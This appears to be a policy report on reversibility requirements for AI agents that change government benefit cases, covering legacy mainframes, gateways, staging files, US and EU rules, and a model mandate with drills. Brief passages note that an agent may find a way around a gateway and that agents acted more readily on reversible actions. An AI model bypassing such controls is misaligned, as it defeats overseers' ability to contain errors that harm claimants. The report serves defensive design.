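A reversal takes money away from someone, so agencies should control reversals more tightly than most repairs. Reopening a closed case, for example, can have a high limit because it restores what the claimant had. For a reversal, the software should require a permitted reason, the original payment number, and two approvals, one of them from a lawyer unless the payment was an obvious duplicate. The agent should be able to propose a reversal but not send one.

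### Money that the government could not get back

Two months after the New York withdrawal, the government won a Supreme Court case partly by arguing that it could not recover money once it had paid. Eight states had sued over the cancellation of teacher-training grants in *Department of Education v. California*, and a district court had temporarily ordered the department to keep paying. On April 4, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four.

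The majority thought the district court probably lacked the power to order the payments, because claims to enforce a contract with the government generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. It then compared the harm on each side. The states had not refuted the government's statement that it was unlikely to recover the grants once it paid them. No recipient had promised to return the money if the government won, and the district court had not required a bond. The states had said they could afford to keep the programs running, and they could sue for the money later.

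An ACH reversal would not have helped the government, since reversals correct errors such as duplicate payments or mistyped amounts, and a payment made under a court order is not an error of that kind. The government could have claimed the money as a debt, but the recipients would probably have spent it on salaries by then. In both cases the government could hold the money while the courts decided, in one because it had already taken the payment back, and in the other because it could not have recovered the money after paying it.

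The Court's reasoning works less well for a person who lives on a monthly benefit. She can't cover $1,500 a month from other funds while a lawsuit continues, and money she wins a year later won't undo an eviction. If an agency withholds every doubtful payment because it might not get the money back, it moves the loss to claimants. It should keep paying while it checks a doubtful case, and accept that it will never recover some of that money.

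## Adding reversibility to old government systems

An agency that buys new software can ask for holds, caps and a full history from the start. But many taxes and benefits run on decades-old systems that few of the remaining staff know how to change safely.

### How old systems work

Until January 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid state pensions from a mainframe, a large central computer. Its programs were written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. According to DWP, staff could use each of its old benefit systems from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and a batch run then processed many records automatically from about 8 p.m. to 4 a.m.

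Overnight batch runs can make a mistake easier to undo before the run and harder to undo afterwards. If a clerk wrongly closes a case at 10 a.m., a colleague can usually reopen it before the evening with no harm done. If nobody does, a typical run recalculates the benefit, prints the notice and prepares the payment, so by morning one wrong entry has led to several others.

Many old programs overwrite the values in a file when they update it, because storage was expensive when programmers designed them. Unless someone copied the file before the program ran, the previous values are lost.

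Adding a deletion mark or a second date to each record is risky. COBOL programs typically find a field by its position in the record, so a new date in the middle shifts every field after it, and every program that reads the file has to be changed to match. There may be nobody who knows which programs those are. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had to redesign the batch service for state pensions because nobody who understood it was left, according to DWP Digital's *Completing our VME-R programme* (2021).

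On some old systems, several operators share one administrator account. The log then records what was done but not who did it, and the software can't enforce a two-person rule because it can't distinguish one operator from another.

Old systems also tend to exchange data with other agencies in overnight files. If the file format has no code for canceling an earlier entry, the agency can't correct a false closure through the file, and somebody has to call the other office.

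### Eleven critical systems in the United States

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) compares 69 old federal systems and identifies the 11 most in need of modernization. Ten agencies run those 11 for work that includes health care, tax processing and national security.

| Finding | Systems, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Outdated programming languages | 8 |
| Known security weaknesses | 7 |
| Hardware or software without support | 4 |
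| Complete modernization plan | 3 |
| Incomplete plan | 6 |
| No plan | 2 |

The 11 systems are 23 to 60 years old. Modernization work has already begun on seven of the eight that lack a complete plan. GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) reports that eight of the 11 also can't use "zero trust", a security method that checks every user at every step instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. Agencies have until 2033 to adopt it. Until then, a stolen agent credential may give access to more of these systems than the agency intended.

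GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons, but National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies one as the Business Master File, which holds business tax records at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It costs $332 million a year to run, nearly as much as the $337 million GAO reported for all ten systems on its previous list, from 2019. In 2024 the IRS estimated that modernizing the file would cost $549 million, but an independent assessment put the cost at $1.25 billion.

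The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it to run existing systems, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). The share was about 75 percent in fiscal year 2015, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2016). By 2025, agencies had modernized only three of the ten critical legacy systems on GAO's 2019 list, and the health department expected to need another decade for its system, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025).

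### Six retrofits

The National Audit Office's *Managing the risks of legacy ICT to public service delivery* (2013) distinguishes three strategies for old systems: leaving them alone, enhancing them and replacing them. The first four options below enhance a system and the last two replace it. The options are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though the order can vary by system.

| Option | What it can undo | What it can't undo |
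|---|---|---|
| Gateway for every agent action | Nothing, but it can refuse an action | Any action it has let through |
| Copy of each record before a change | The agent's change to that record | Later effects, such as a payment |
| Capture of the database's change log | Anyone's changes to the database, including those by batch programs | Changes to files outside the database |
| Staging file checked before the nightly run | All the agent's proposals, until the run starts | The results of the run, unless staff kept the earlier file |
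| Gradual replacement | Changes in functions that have moved to new software | Changes in functions still on the old system |
| Full replacement | Changes to the agency's own data, if the designers planned for it | Letters, payments and other external effects |

A gateway is a program between the agent and the old system that accepts only a fixed list of operations. It applies the caps, logs every request and passes on the permitted ones, often by filling in the same screens a clerk would use. The agency has to keep the old system's password inside the gateway and block every other connection, or the agent may find a way around the gateway. The system of record would be a better place for the caps, but an old system may not be able to enforce them.

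The gateway can also save a copy of each record before changing it. The copy has to include every field. If the clerk's screen shows the monthly amount but not the deductions, a copy taken from that screen can't restore the deductions.

If the old system's database keeps a change log, the agency can copy that log to locked storage without changing the COBOL programs. Some logs contain only the new values, so staff also need an earlier copy of the data to find the old ones. Systems that keep their records in plain files may have no such log. Event sourcing would require far more work, because every program that changes a record would have to write events instead.

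In a gradual replacement, the agency moves one function at a time to new software, perhaps starting with address changes. For years, both systems may hold some of the same data, so a change undone in one must also be undone in the other. If the agency never finishes the replacement, it will have to keep maintaining both.

Full replacement gives designers the most freedom, but the switch can harm claimants. In November 2026, New York spent $188 million to replace its decades-old unemployment system (Wooten, 2026, *New York replacing decades-old unemployment system; temporary shutdown will delay payments*). The state planned to shut the old system down for 9 to 12 days while it moved more than 5 billion records (Campbell and Chen, 2026, *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade*). About 106,000 people had claimed benefits in one week of October, and tens of thousands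 faced a delay of at least a week. The new system lets claimants file online and see account updates immediately, according to the New York State Department of Labor (2026, *New York launches upgraded unemployment insurance system*).

### A staging file for the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency still runs on an old mainframe with the same operating hours as DWP's. The agent can read cases but can't change them. It can only add lines to a staging file, each with a case number, the current value, the proposed value and the reason for the change.

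| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | The gateway closes the staging file and counts the proposals of each type |
| 5 to 7 p.m. | A program compares the counts and dollar totals with the caps, and two reviewers read a sample of 75 proposals |
| 7 p.m. | Clerks log off, and the program drops any proposal whose current value has changed since the agent read the case |
| 7:15 p.m. | The program copies the whole case file to locked storage |
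| 8 p.m. | The nightly run applies the remaining proposals |

The count check caps closures at 2,000 a day, so if the agent proposes 40,000, its file fails. The nightly run goes ahead without the file, so clerks' changes and the month's payments aren't late. Staff delete the file the next morning, and no claimant learns of the mistake.

If five of an ordinary day's 500 closures are wrong, a random sample of 75 has a 44 percent chance of missing all five. Suppose staff discover the errors at noon on Wednesday, after Tuesday's run has closed the cases. Reloading all of Tuesday evening's copy would also reverse the 495 correct closures, so staff should take only the five old records from it, check whether those cases have changed since, and put the corrections into Wednesday's staging file. The cases will then be open again on Thursday morning.

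If staff discover the error on Thursday instead, Wednesday evening's copy already contains the wrongful closures, so staff need Tuesday's. The agency therefore needs to keep more than the previous day's copy. It could keep each copy for 90 days to allow for late complaints. A million cases at 10 kilobytes each, excluding scanned letters, take up 10 gigabytes. Ninety copies take up 900 gigabytes and cost about $18 a month to store at the earlier price of $20 per terabyte.

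The run also produces letters, payment orders and a file for the school meals office. A small program can search this output for case numbers that appear in the staging file and hold the matching items for four working days. This program works on finished files, so nobody has to change the COBOL programs.

These checks have to come before the run because there is little time to repeat it afterwards. If an operator notices a bad file at 2 a.m. and restarts an eight-hour run, it will finish at 10 a.m., three hours after the offices need the system. Faster hardware helps. When DWP moved its jobseeker's benefit to new machines, overnight processing fell from five hours to one, which would leave time to repeat a run before morning.

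A restart can also apply the same staging file twice, so each file needs an idempotency key, as a payment order does.

### A replacement that worked and one that stalled

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began planning to replace its old mainframes in 2014, after earlier attempts had failed. It first considered outsourcing the work but took over the project itself in 2016, with a supplier's help. By March 2021 it had moved 11 systems that together paid out more than £150 billion a year. The project cost £143 million, and DWP expected to save £257 million on licensing and hosting by 2028/29, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP completes in-house VME replacement project*.

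The project started with winter fuel payments, one of the smallest systems, and reached the largest only after four years of practice. The team aimed for a like-for-like copy, so it didn't have to redesign the benefits at the same time. Some of the staff had written the original programs, and a few came out of retirement to help. DWP Digital says it didn't lose a single day of processing because of the move. This is the department's own account, and the savings were a forecast.

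A like-for-like copy also preserves many of the old system's limits. DWP's records are now in a modern database, which makes version history easier to add, but the move alone did not make it easier to restore a wrongly ended benefit.

The IRS has had much less success with its Individual Master File, the authoritative record of individual tax accounts, which is more than 60 years old. It abandoned one replacement in 2009 and started another, and in 2022 it set a target of 2030 for finishing it. GAO reported in 2023 that the IRS had since suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to higher priorities, which left the target date unknown. The National Taxpayers Union later gave 2030 as the expected date again and noted that the IRS had lost 23 percent of its technology staff.

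In 2024 the IRS also postponed the switch to its new processing software until after the 2025 tax season, which could cost $70 million, according to Government Executive. Then-commissioner Danny Werfel feared that a failed launch would pull staff away from other modernization projects. The postponement was probably right, since the IRS could already use the new software's data without making it the system of record. The earlier suspension did more damage because it took people off work that the replacement depended on.

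A finished migration may not save money either. The US housing department received $13.85 million from a federal fund to move off a Unisys mainframe and expected to save about $48 million by 2029. In March 2026, its officials told GAO that the project would save nothing because the move to the cloud and the transition had cost more than planned. An agency shouldn't rely on such savings to pay for recovery features.

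### Waiting for modernization or keeping agents out

There is a reasonable case for delaying any reversibility mandate until an agency has modernized. Money spent on an old system may be wasted when the agency retires it, and a careless change could stop a million payments. The few people who can safely change the old code are also often needed to work on its replacement.

But the wait for modernization may never end. Two of GAO's 11 systems have no modernization plan, and the agriculture department expects to finish modernizing its system in 2031. In May 2025 the US Labor Department canceled grants that were helping states modernize their unemployment systems (Alms, 2025, *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states*). An August 2026 audit found gaps in planning, cost estimates and oversight that could further delay the overhaul of veterans' benefits software (Graham, 2026,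 *VA’s benefits system overhaul is running into some familiar problems*).

AI may help agencies update old systems sooner. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US Transportation Department has used it to shorten software development by that amount. OpenAI's newest models are also much better at translating COBOL than earlier ones, but *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) notes that it is harder to preserve the business rules, exact arithmetic and behavior in live use. If a translated program rounds each of a million monthly benefit payments down by one cent, claimants lose a total of $10,000 a month, and few will notice. Staff still have to run the old and new programs side by side and explain every difference.

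The argument for delay is also weaker for cheaper retrofits such as a gateway or a staging file, because they don't require changes to the old code and the agency can connect them to the new system later.

The opposite position is that agents should have no write access to any system that can't undo their changes. This rule is easy to audit, and the agency can manage it for closures, since checking and entering an ordinary day's 500 would occupy about three full-time caseworkers. But a clerk who copies the agent's proposals without reading them makes the same changes, and the system still can't undo them. A ban can also hurt claimants if it creates a backlog. A claimant whose new address isn't entered for two weeks may miss a notice sent to the old one.

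A staging file addresses most of the concerns behind the ban, because the agent never writes to the old system and a separate program applies only the changes that pass the checks. Before using this arrangement, the agency should still have to show that it can reverse errors by wrongly closing some test cases, running the nightly batch, and restoring the cases from the kept file before the next payment is due. If the agency fails this test, the agent should stay read-only, even if the law gives the old system a waiver.

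## What existing rules require and how a reversibility requirement could be written

No government-wide US rule appears to require agencies to prove they can reverse an AI agent's mistakes before letting it change live cases. Federal agencies must back up their systems and manage the risks of AI. But most of the recovery rules deal with system failures, and a system can close the wrong person's case while working normally.

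### Recovery controls in federal security rules

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the risk. Agencies start from NIST's low, moderate or high baseline of security controls and adapt it. The table shows what the recovery controls would do after the benefits agency's agent wrongly closes 40,000 cases in one night.

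| Control | Low | Moderate | High | Effect on the 40,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-9: back up data regularly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preserves the old values, if the agency keeps the copies long enough |
| CP-9(2): restore a sample of the backups as a test | No | No | Yes | Gives some evidence that staff can read the copies |
| CP-10: recover the system after a disruption | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, because nothing was disrupted |
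| CP-10(2): recover transactions | No | Yes | Yes | None, because every closure was saved correctly |
| CP-10(4): restore components within a set time | No | No | Yes | None, because no component failed |
| CM-2(3): keep earlier configurations | No | Yes | Yes | Lets staff bring back the agent's old settings, but not the cases |
| CM-3: review and approve system changes | No | Yes | Yes | May stop a faulty new version, but not a faulty decision |

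FISMA defines information security as protection against unauthorized access, modification and destruction. If an agency has authorized an agent to close cases, a wrong closure may not count as a security failure. The law also mentions "improper" modification, which could cover a wrong closure, but none of these protections includes checking whether a decision was right.

An agency can also drop some of these controls. NIST lists CP-9(2), CP-10(2) and CP-10(4) among the controls that support only availability, meaning that people can use the system when they need it. Suppose an agency rates its case system moderate for confidentiality but low for availability, because staff could work on paper for a week. The system gets the moderate baseline, but the agency may remove CP-10(2) if a risk assessment supports this. It has to record the reason and get approval from a responsible official. None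 of the baselines include CP-4(4), which calls for a full recovery of the system during tests.

In August 2025, NIST added three controls to its catalog. According to NIST, they cover the format of log data, finding the cause of a failed software update, and designing systems that keep their critical functions running during an attack. The last comes closest to containment. It focuses on limiting damage, but each organization chooses its own goals and techniques, according to CSF Tools' *SA-24*, a copy of the control text. NIST did not change the baselines, according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, so the three controls apply only where an agency decides to add them.

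NIST also plans overlays (sets of controls adapted to one kind of system) for single agents and for groups of agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated October 20, 2026, still describes both as proposals. They are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they may leave the same gap.

### OMB's rules on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, comes closer to protecting claimants in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The policy covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it determines whether people remain eligible for a benefit, so the benefits agency's agent almost certainly qualifies.

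The agency must test such an agent before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who work with it. It must also provide human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If the agency does not meet these requirements, it must safely stop using the AI.

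None of these requirements would make the agency reopen the 40,000 cases. OMB does not define a fail-safe, and an agency could reasonably count a stop switch as one, even though it would only prevent further closures. The duty to stop using the AI does not mention decisions it has already made. The agency can leave appeals to its existing process, in which 40,000 people may each have to notice the mistake and complain.

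M-25-21 applies to functions that use or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them, so it probably leaves out the database history, the mail queue and the payment checks, where most of the work of reversing a closure takes place. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though they must still follow the minimum practices "where practicable" and let people opt out "when possible". Even a 1 percent pilot at the benefits agency would affect 10,000 people.

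The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, and the officer must certify every year that it is still valid. OMB sets no limit on how often the officer may do so.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the requirements or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* names six that did so, including the Labor Department and NASA. Others reclassified some of their uses, and a few of the 28 agencies that FedScoop contacted appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassification can be legitimate, but it exempts a system from the rules entirely. For instance, OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but the government's personnel office wrote in August that AI supporting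 the evaluation of applicants probably is not, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

OMB does not seem to have issued a separate rule for agents. No memo title on its list through June 24, 2026, mentions them.

### Newer rules and guidance on agents

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, including two from the United States, gave reversibility a much larger role. They advise organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. They also recommend that organizations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

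The six agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agency that followed this advice would not let an agent end benefits, whereas OMB allows it under the conditions above. The guidance on rollback covers returning an agent to its earlier behavior, but not restoring the records it changed.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) released its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* in June 2026. Agencies that explore, develop or use AI agents "are expected to apply" it, but the DTA describes it as "best practice guidance", so its legal force is weak. The real-time monitoring and stop switches it calls for also take effect only after a closure has started to spread.

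Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first. Article 14 sets no deadline for reversing an output, and an official can reverse the closure of a benefits case without making up for a missed payment.

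| Rule | Status | How it deals with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| FISMA and NIST's baselines | Binding on federal agencies, which may adapt the baselines | Backups and recovery after a disruption |
| NIST's three controls of 2025 | Optional unless an agency adopts them | Surviving attacks and learning from failed updates |
| OMB's M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies, but gives the public no rights | Fail-safes, human review and appeals, with exceptions |
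| Joint guidance of May 2026 | Advisory | Classifying actions by reversibility and approving risky ones |
| Australia's addendum of June 2026 | Guidance that agencies are expected to apply | Monitoring, pausing and stopping agents |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding from December 2, 2027 | Power to reverse an output and stop the system |

### A model requirement

A requirement that protects claimants from a valid but wrong act could read as follows. It uses Waghmare and Sufi's classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible).

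1. *Coverage.* This requirement covers any software that chooses which cases to act on, or changes many cases at once, if it can affect a person's benefit, legal status, money or official record. It also covers the agency's other systems that pass the change on. Neither an official's approval nor pilot status exempts the software.
2. *Action inventory.* The agency lists every action the software can take, its worst effect, who can reverse it, by when and at what cost. Two people who did not build the software agree on a class for each action. The agency updates the list before it changes a tool.
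3. *Recovery.* For each action in classes R1 to R3, the agency sets a recovery method and a time limit. Recovery is complete when the agency has corrected the record, the payment, the notice and the copies it sent to others.
4. *Irreversible effects.* The agency holds effects that it could not reverse after release for at least as long as it takes to detect an error. If it cannot hold them, two officials approve the operation. A cap keeps the number of cases within what staff can repair before the next payment is due. Two officials from different offices must approve any exception, which expires the same day.
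5. *Drills.* Every six months and after each major change, an evaluator from outside the program plants errors in test cases and times the recovery. If the agency misses a limit, the software may only read records until the agency passes.
6. *Publication.* The agency publishes its classes, caps and drill results, along with every real error that affected more than 100 people and the time it took to repair. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.
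7. *Waivers.* The agency head may waive one clause for one system for up to 12 months, starting ten working days after the agency publishes the reason and the substitute protection. Renewal requires OMB's consent. When a waiver expires, the software may only read records. Nobody may waive the drills.

The first clause deliberately avoids the term "AI". M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but an ordinary batch program can also close 40,000 cases, and the SEVIS terminations did not involve AI. Definitions can also change suddenly. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A rule that describes what the software can do to a person's case should still apply after such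 a change.

Agencies can build the inventory on one they already maintain. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to list their uses of AI every year. An entry such as "reviews continued eligibility" does not show that the agent can also send a notice, so the agency would attach the list of the agent's actions to the entry.

The third clause prevents an agency from treating a reversal as complete when it has only corrected the database. If the agency has reopened the case but the school meals office has not put the claimant's children back on its list, the time limit continues to run.

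Clause 4 lets two officials send an urgent warning immediately. It also requires their approval before the agency releases a payment file, because the agency can't reliably get the money back afterward. For ordinary closures, the hold replaces individual approvals.

### What an inspector would ask for

An inspector at the benefits agency should ask for a document under each clause, then try something that would expose a false one.

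| Clause | What the agency hands over | How the inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A list with the agent, the annual-increase program and the bulk-edit tool | Compares it with every account that can change the case database |
| Action inventory | The agent's 20 tools, with classes and deadlines | Runs three tools on dummy cases and looks for unlisted effects |
| Recovery | Limits of one working day to reopen a case and two to correct outside copies | Times the last ten real corrections |
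| Irreversible effects | A hold of four working days and a cap of 2,000 closures a day | Submits 2,001 dummy closures, then tries to lift the cap from one account |
| Drills | Results of the last two | Chooses the errors for the next one |
| Publication | The public results page | Compares it with the internal error log |
| Waivers | One for an old payment program, ending June 30, 2027 | Checks after that date that the program can no longer change records |

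The drill is the strongest evidence, because a badly prepared agency can still write a good recovery plan. Suppose the evaluator works in a copy of the case database that cannot send real letters or payments. She plants 6,000 closures, the most the cap allows over three simulated days. Of these, 4,500 are wrong and 1,500 are correct. Staff know only that something has gone wrong. They have to find the faulty run, cancel the waiting notices and decide which cases to reopen.

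Having caseworkers review all 6,000 would be expensive, so they review a random sample of 300, while the software cancels and reopens at full scale. If the sample contains 225 wrong closures and 75 correct ones, the result might be:

| | In the sample | Estimate for all 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures that staff failed to reopen | 9 of 225 | 180 people without their benefit |
| Correct closures that staff reopened | 6 of 75 | 120 people paid in error, $180,000 a month |
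| Review time | 60 hours | 1,200 hours |

The inspector needs both error counts because an agency could bring the first to zero by reopening everything, but it would then pay 1,500 people who are no longer eligible.

The review time also shows that the cap is too high. Each case took 12 minutes in the drill instead of the ten the agency had assumed, so its 25 caseworkers can repair only 5,000 cases a week. With three days to detect an error, the agency has to lower the cap from 2,000 closures a day to about 1,650 or assign more caseworkers.

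Once a year, the drill should also include a full rebuild of the linked systems on empty machines.

### The case for a mandate

Claimants suffer from a wrongful closure, but other people decide whether to pay for a recovery system. When the benefits agency wrongly closes 40,000 cases, it spends $60 million less that month, so nobody will notice the problem from its budget. Claimants can't switch to another agency, and even if they could, most would have no way to judge the software.

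Buyers can't easily make up for this by choosing well, because public documents about agents rarely describe recovery clearly, as Shi and DiFranzo found. A common requirement would give vendors a reason to build in recovery and agencies a way to compare products.

Even Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who wants agents to work without a person in the loop, favors some regulation. Will reported that Rojas cited railroads and nuclear energy as industries the country has regulated well.

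A binding rule can also help staff under pressure. A mandatory hold, for example, would have given Social Security staff something to cite when their superiors rushed the list of false deaths. But the leaders who wanted speed might have signed a waiver, so the model makes waivers public ten working days before they take effect.

### Objections to a mandate

Cost is the most obvious objection. At the benefits agency, reading 75 closures a day at three minutes each takes about 940 hours a year, and two drills take perhaps 300 more. At an assumed $75 an hour, this staff time costs about $93,000 a year, plus $9,000 for 90 days of protected backups. Checking and reopening 40,000 cases at ten minutes each would cost $500,000. If caps and holds limited the error to 6,000 cases, the repair would cost $75,000. The requirement would then pay for itself in staff time if it limited one such error about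 every four years.

That estimate leaves out the cost of building the software, which could be far higher on a 40-year-old mainframe. It also leaves out the rent that claimants could not pay. An agency with a small program and few irreversible actions may still find the cost hard to justify, and the requirement should probably exempt software that can affect only a few dozen people.

A mandate would also delay useful agents, so backlogs would grow and claimants would wait longer. But the delay need not apply to the whole agent. An agent that only reads files and drafts proposals for a caseworker needs no recovery method, so an agency can deploy that version first and add each power to act once it has passed a drill.

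Small agencies will have more trouble meeting a reversibility requirement than large ones. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, warns that agencies with few resources may struggle to meet even the current rules. The agency that supervises offenders in Washington, for example, was still developing its waiver policy when it published its compliance plan. A shared gateway, message queue and drill scripts would help, but each small agency would still need someone who knows its payments and letters.

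Agencies are likely to comply only on paper. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. Nearly half of federal agencies had not published their AI inventories, although they were demonstrably using machine learning. Drills make paper compliance harder because someone outside the program chooses the errors and times the drill. Agencies may still learn to pass the drill without improving much else, so evaluators should vary the errors and sometimes use ones from real incidents.

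Longer histories and more backups also give thieves more medical and bank details to steal. The agency can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by setting fixed deletion dates, encrypting each case with a separate key, and using made-up personal data in the drills. The requirement should therefore set both a minimum and a maximum period for keeping recovery data, and leave records law to govern how long official records are kept.

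False confidence is harder to answer because no drafting can fully prevent it. Managers who know that staff can reopen a case may approve closures less carefully, and agents in one experiment acted more readily when an action was reversible. Publishing the R4 actions reminds managers what they can't undo. An agency could also measure the effect by tracking how many wrong closures reviewers catch before and after it introduces the recovery tools. If they catch fewer afterward, the tools may be making closures less safe.

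A technical rule can become outdated within a few years. The model requirement sets results, such as reopening a case within one working day, and does not prescribe event sourcing or any other method, but it would still need regular revision. OMB's memo on the neutrality of language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), expires two years after publication unless OMB's director decides otherwise. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a rule, but if a reversibility requirement expired through neglect, the agents would keep their access without the requirement's limits. A fixed review date is safer because the rule stays in force in the meantime.

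### Statute, OMB policy or contract terms

| | Statute | OMB policy | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually years | Months | Weeks for a new contract |
| Who has to comply | Anyone Congress names, including states that take federal money | Federal agencies | The vendor |
| Who can enforce it | Courts, inspectors and, if Congress allows, claimants | Mainly OMB and the agency itself | The agency |
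| How it ends | Congress changes it | OMB replaces it | The contract expires or the parties amend it |

Congress could give claimants rights that neither of the other routes can, such as a right to have payments resume while the agency investigates a mass error. It could also set requirements for state agencies, which run unemployment insurance and several other large benefits but which OMB's memos to federal agencies do not bind. Because a statute is slow to change, it should contain the duty to recover, the drills and the rights of claimants, and leave the time limits to OMB.

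OMB can act sooner and already has the inventories and waiver reports to build on, but the next administration can quickly reverse its policy. M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memo after about a year, and according to Langevin, it dropped the earlier right to opt out and loosened the standard for waivers.

Contract terms are the only option an agency can use without waiting for anyone else. OMB used this route in its memo on neutrality, which required agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and to amend existing contracts before using an option to extend them. A reversibility clause could follow the same timetable. It could require the vendor to supply a tested undo for each tool or declare that none exists, keep old values for 90 days, and take part in two drills a year. Rojas told the same conference that vendors would have to "up their game" in the AI tools that agencies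 buy. An agency could give them a strong incentive to do so by withholding part of the fee until the product passes a drill.

A contract does not cover software the agency wrote itself, and a vendor cannot be responsible for letters and payments that other offices control. An agency can also decide not to enforce its own contract. The benefits agency should therefore put the clause in its next purchase contract and apply the rest of the requirement as internal policy, while OMB and Congress decide whether to make other agencies do the same.
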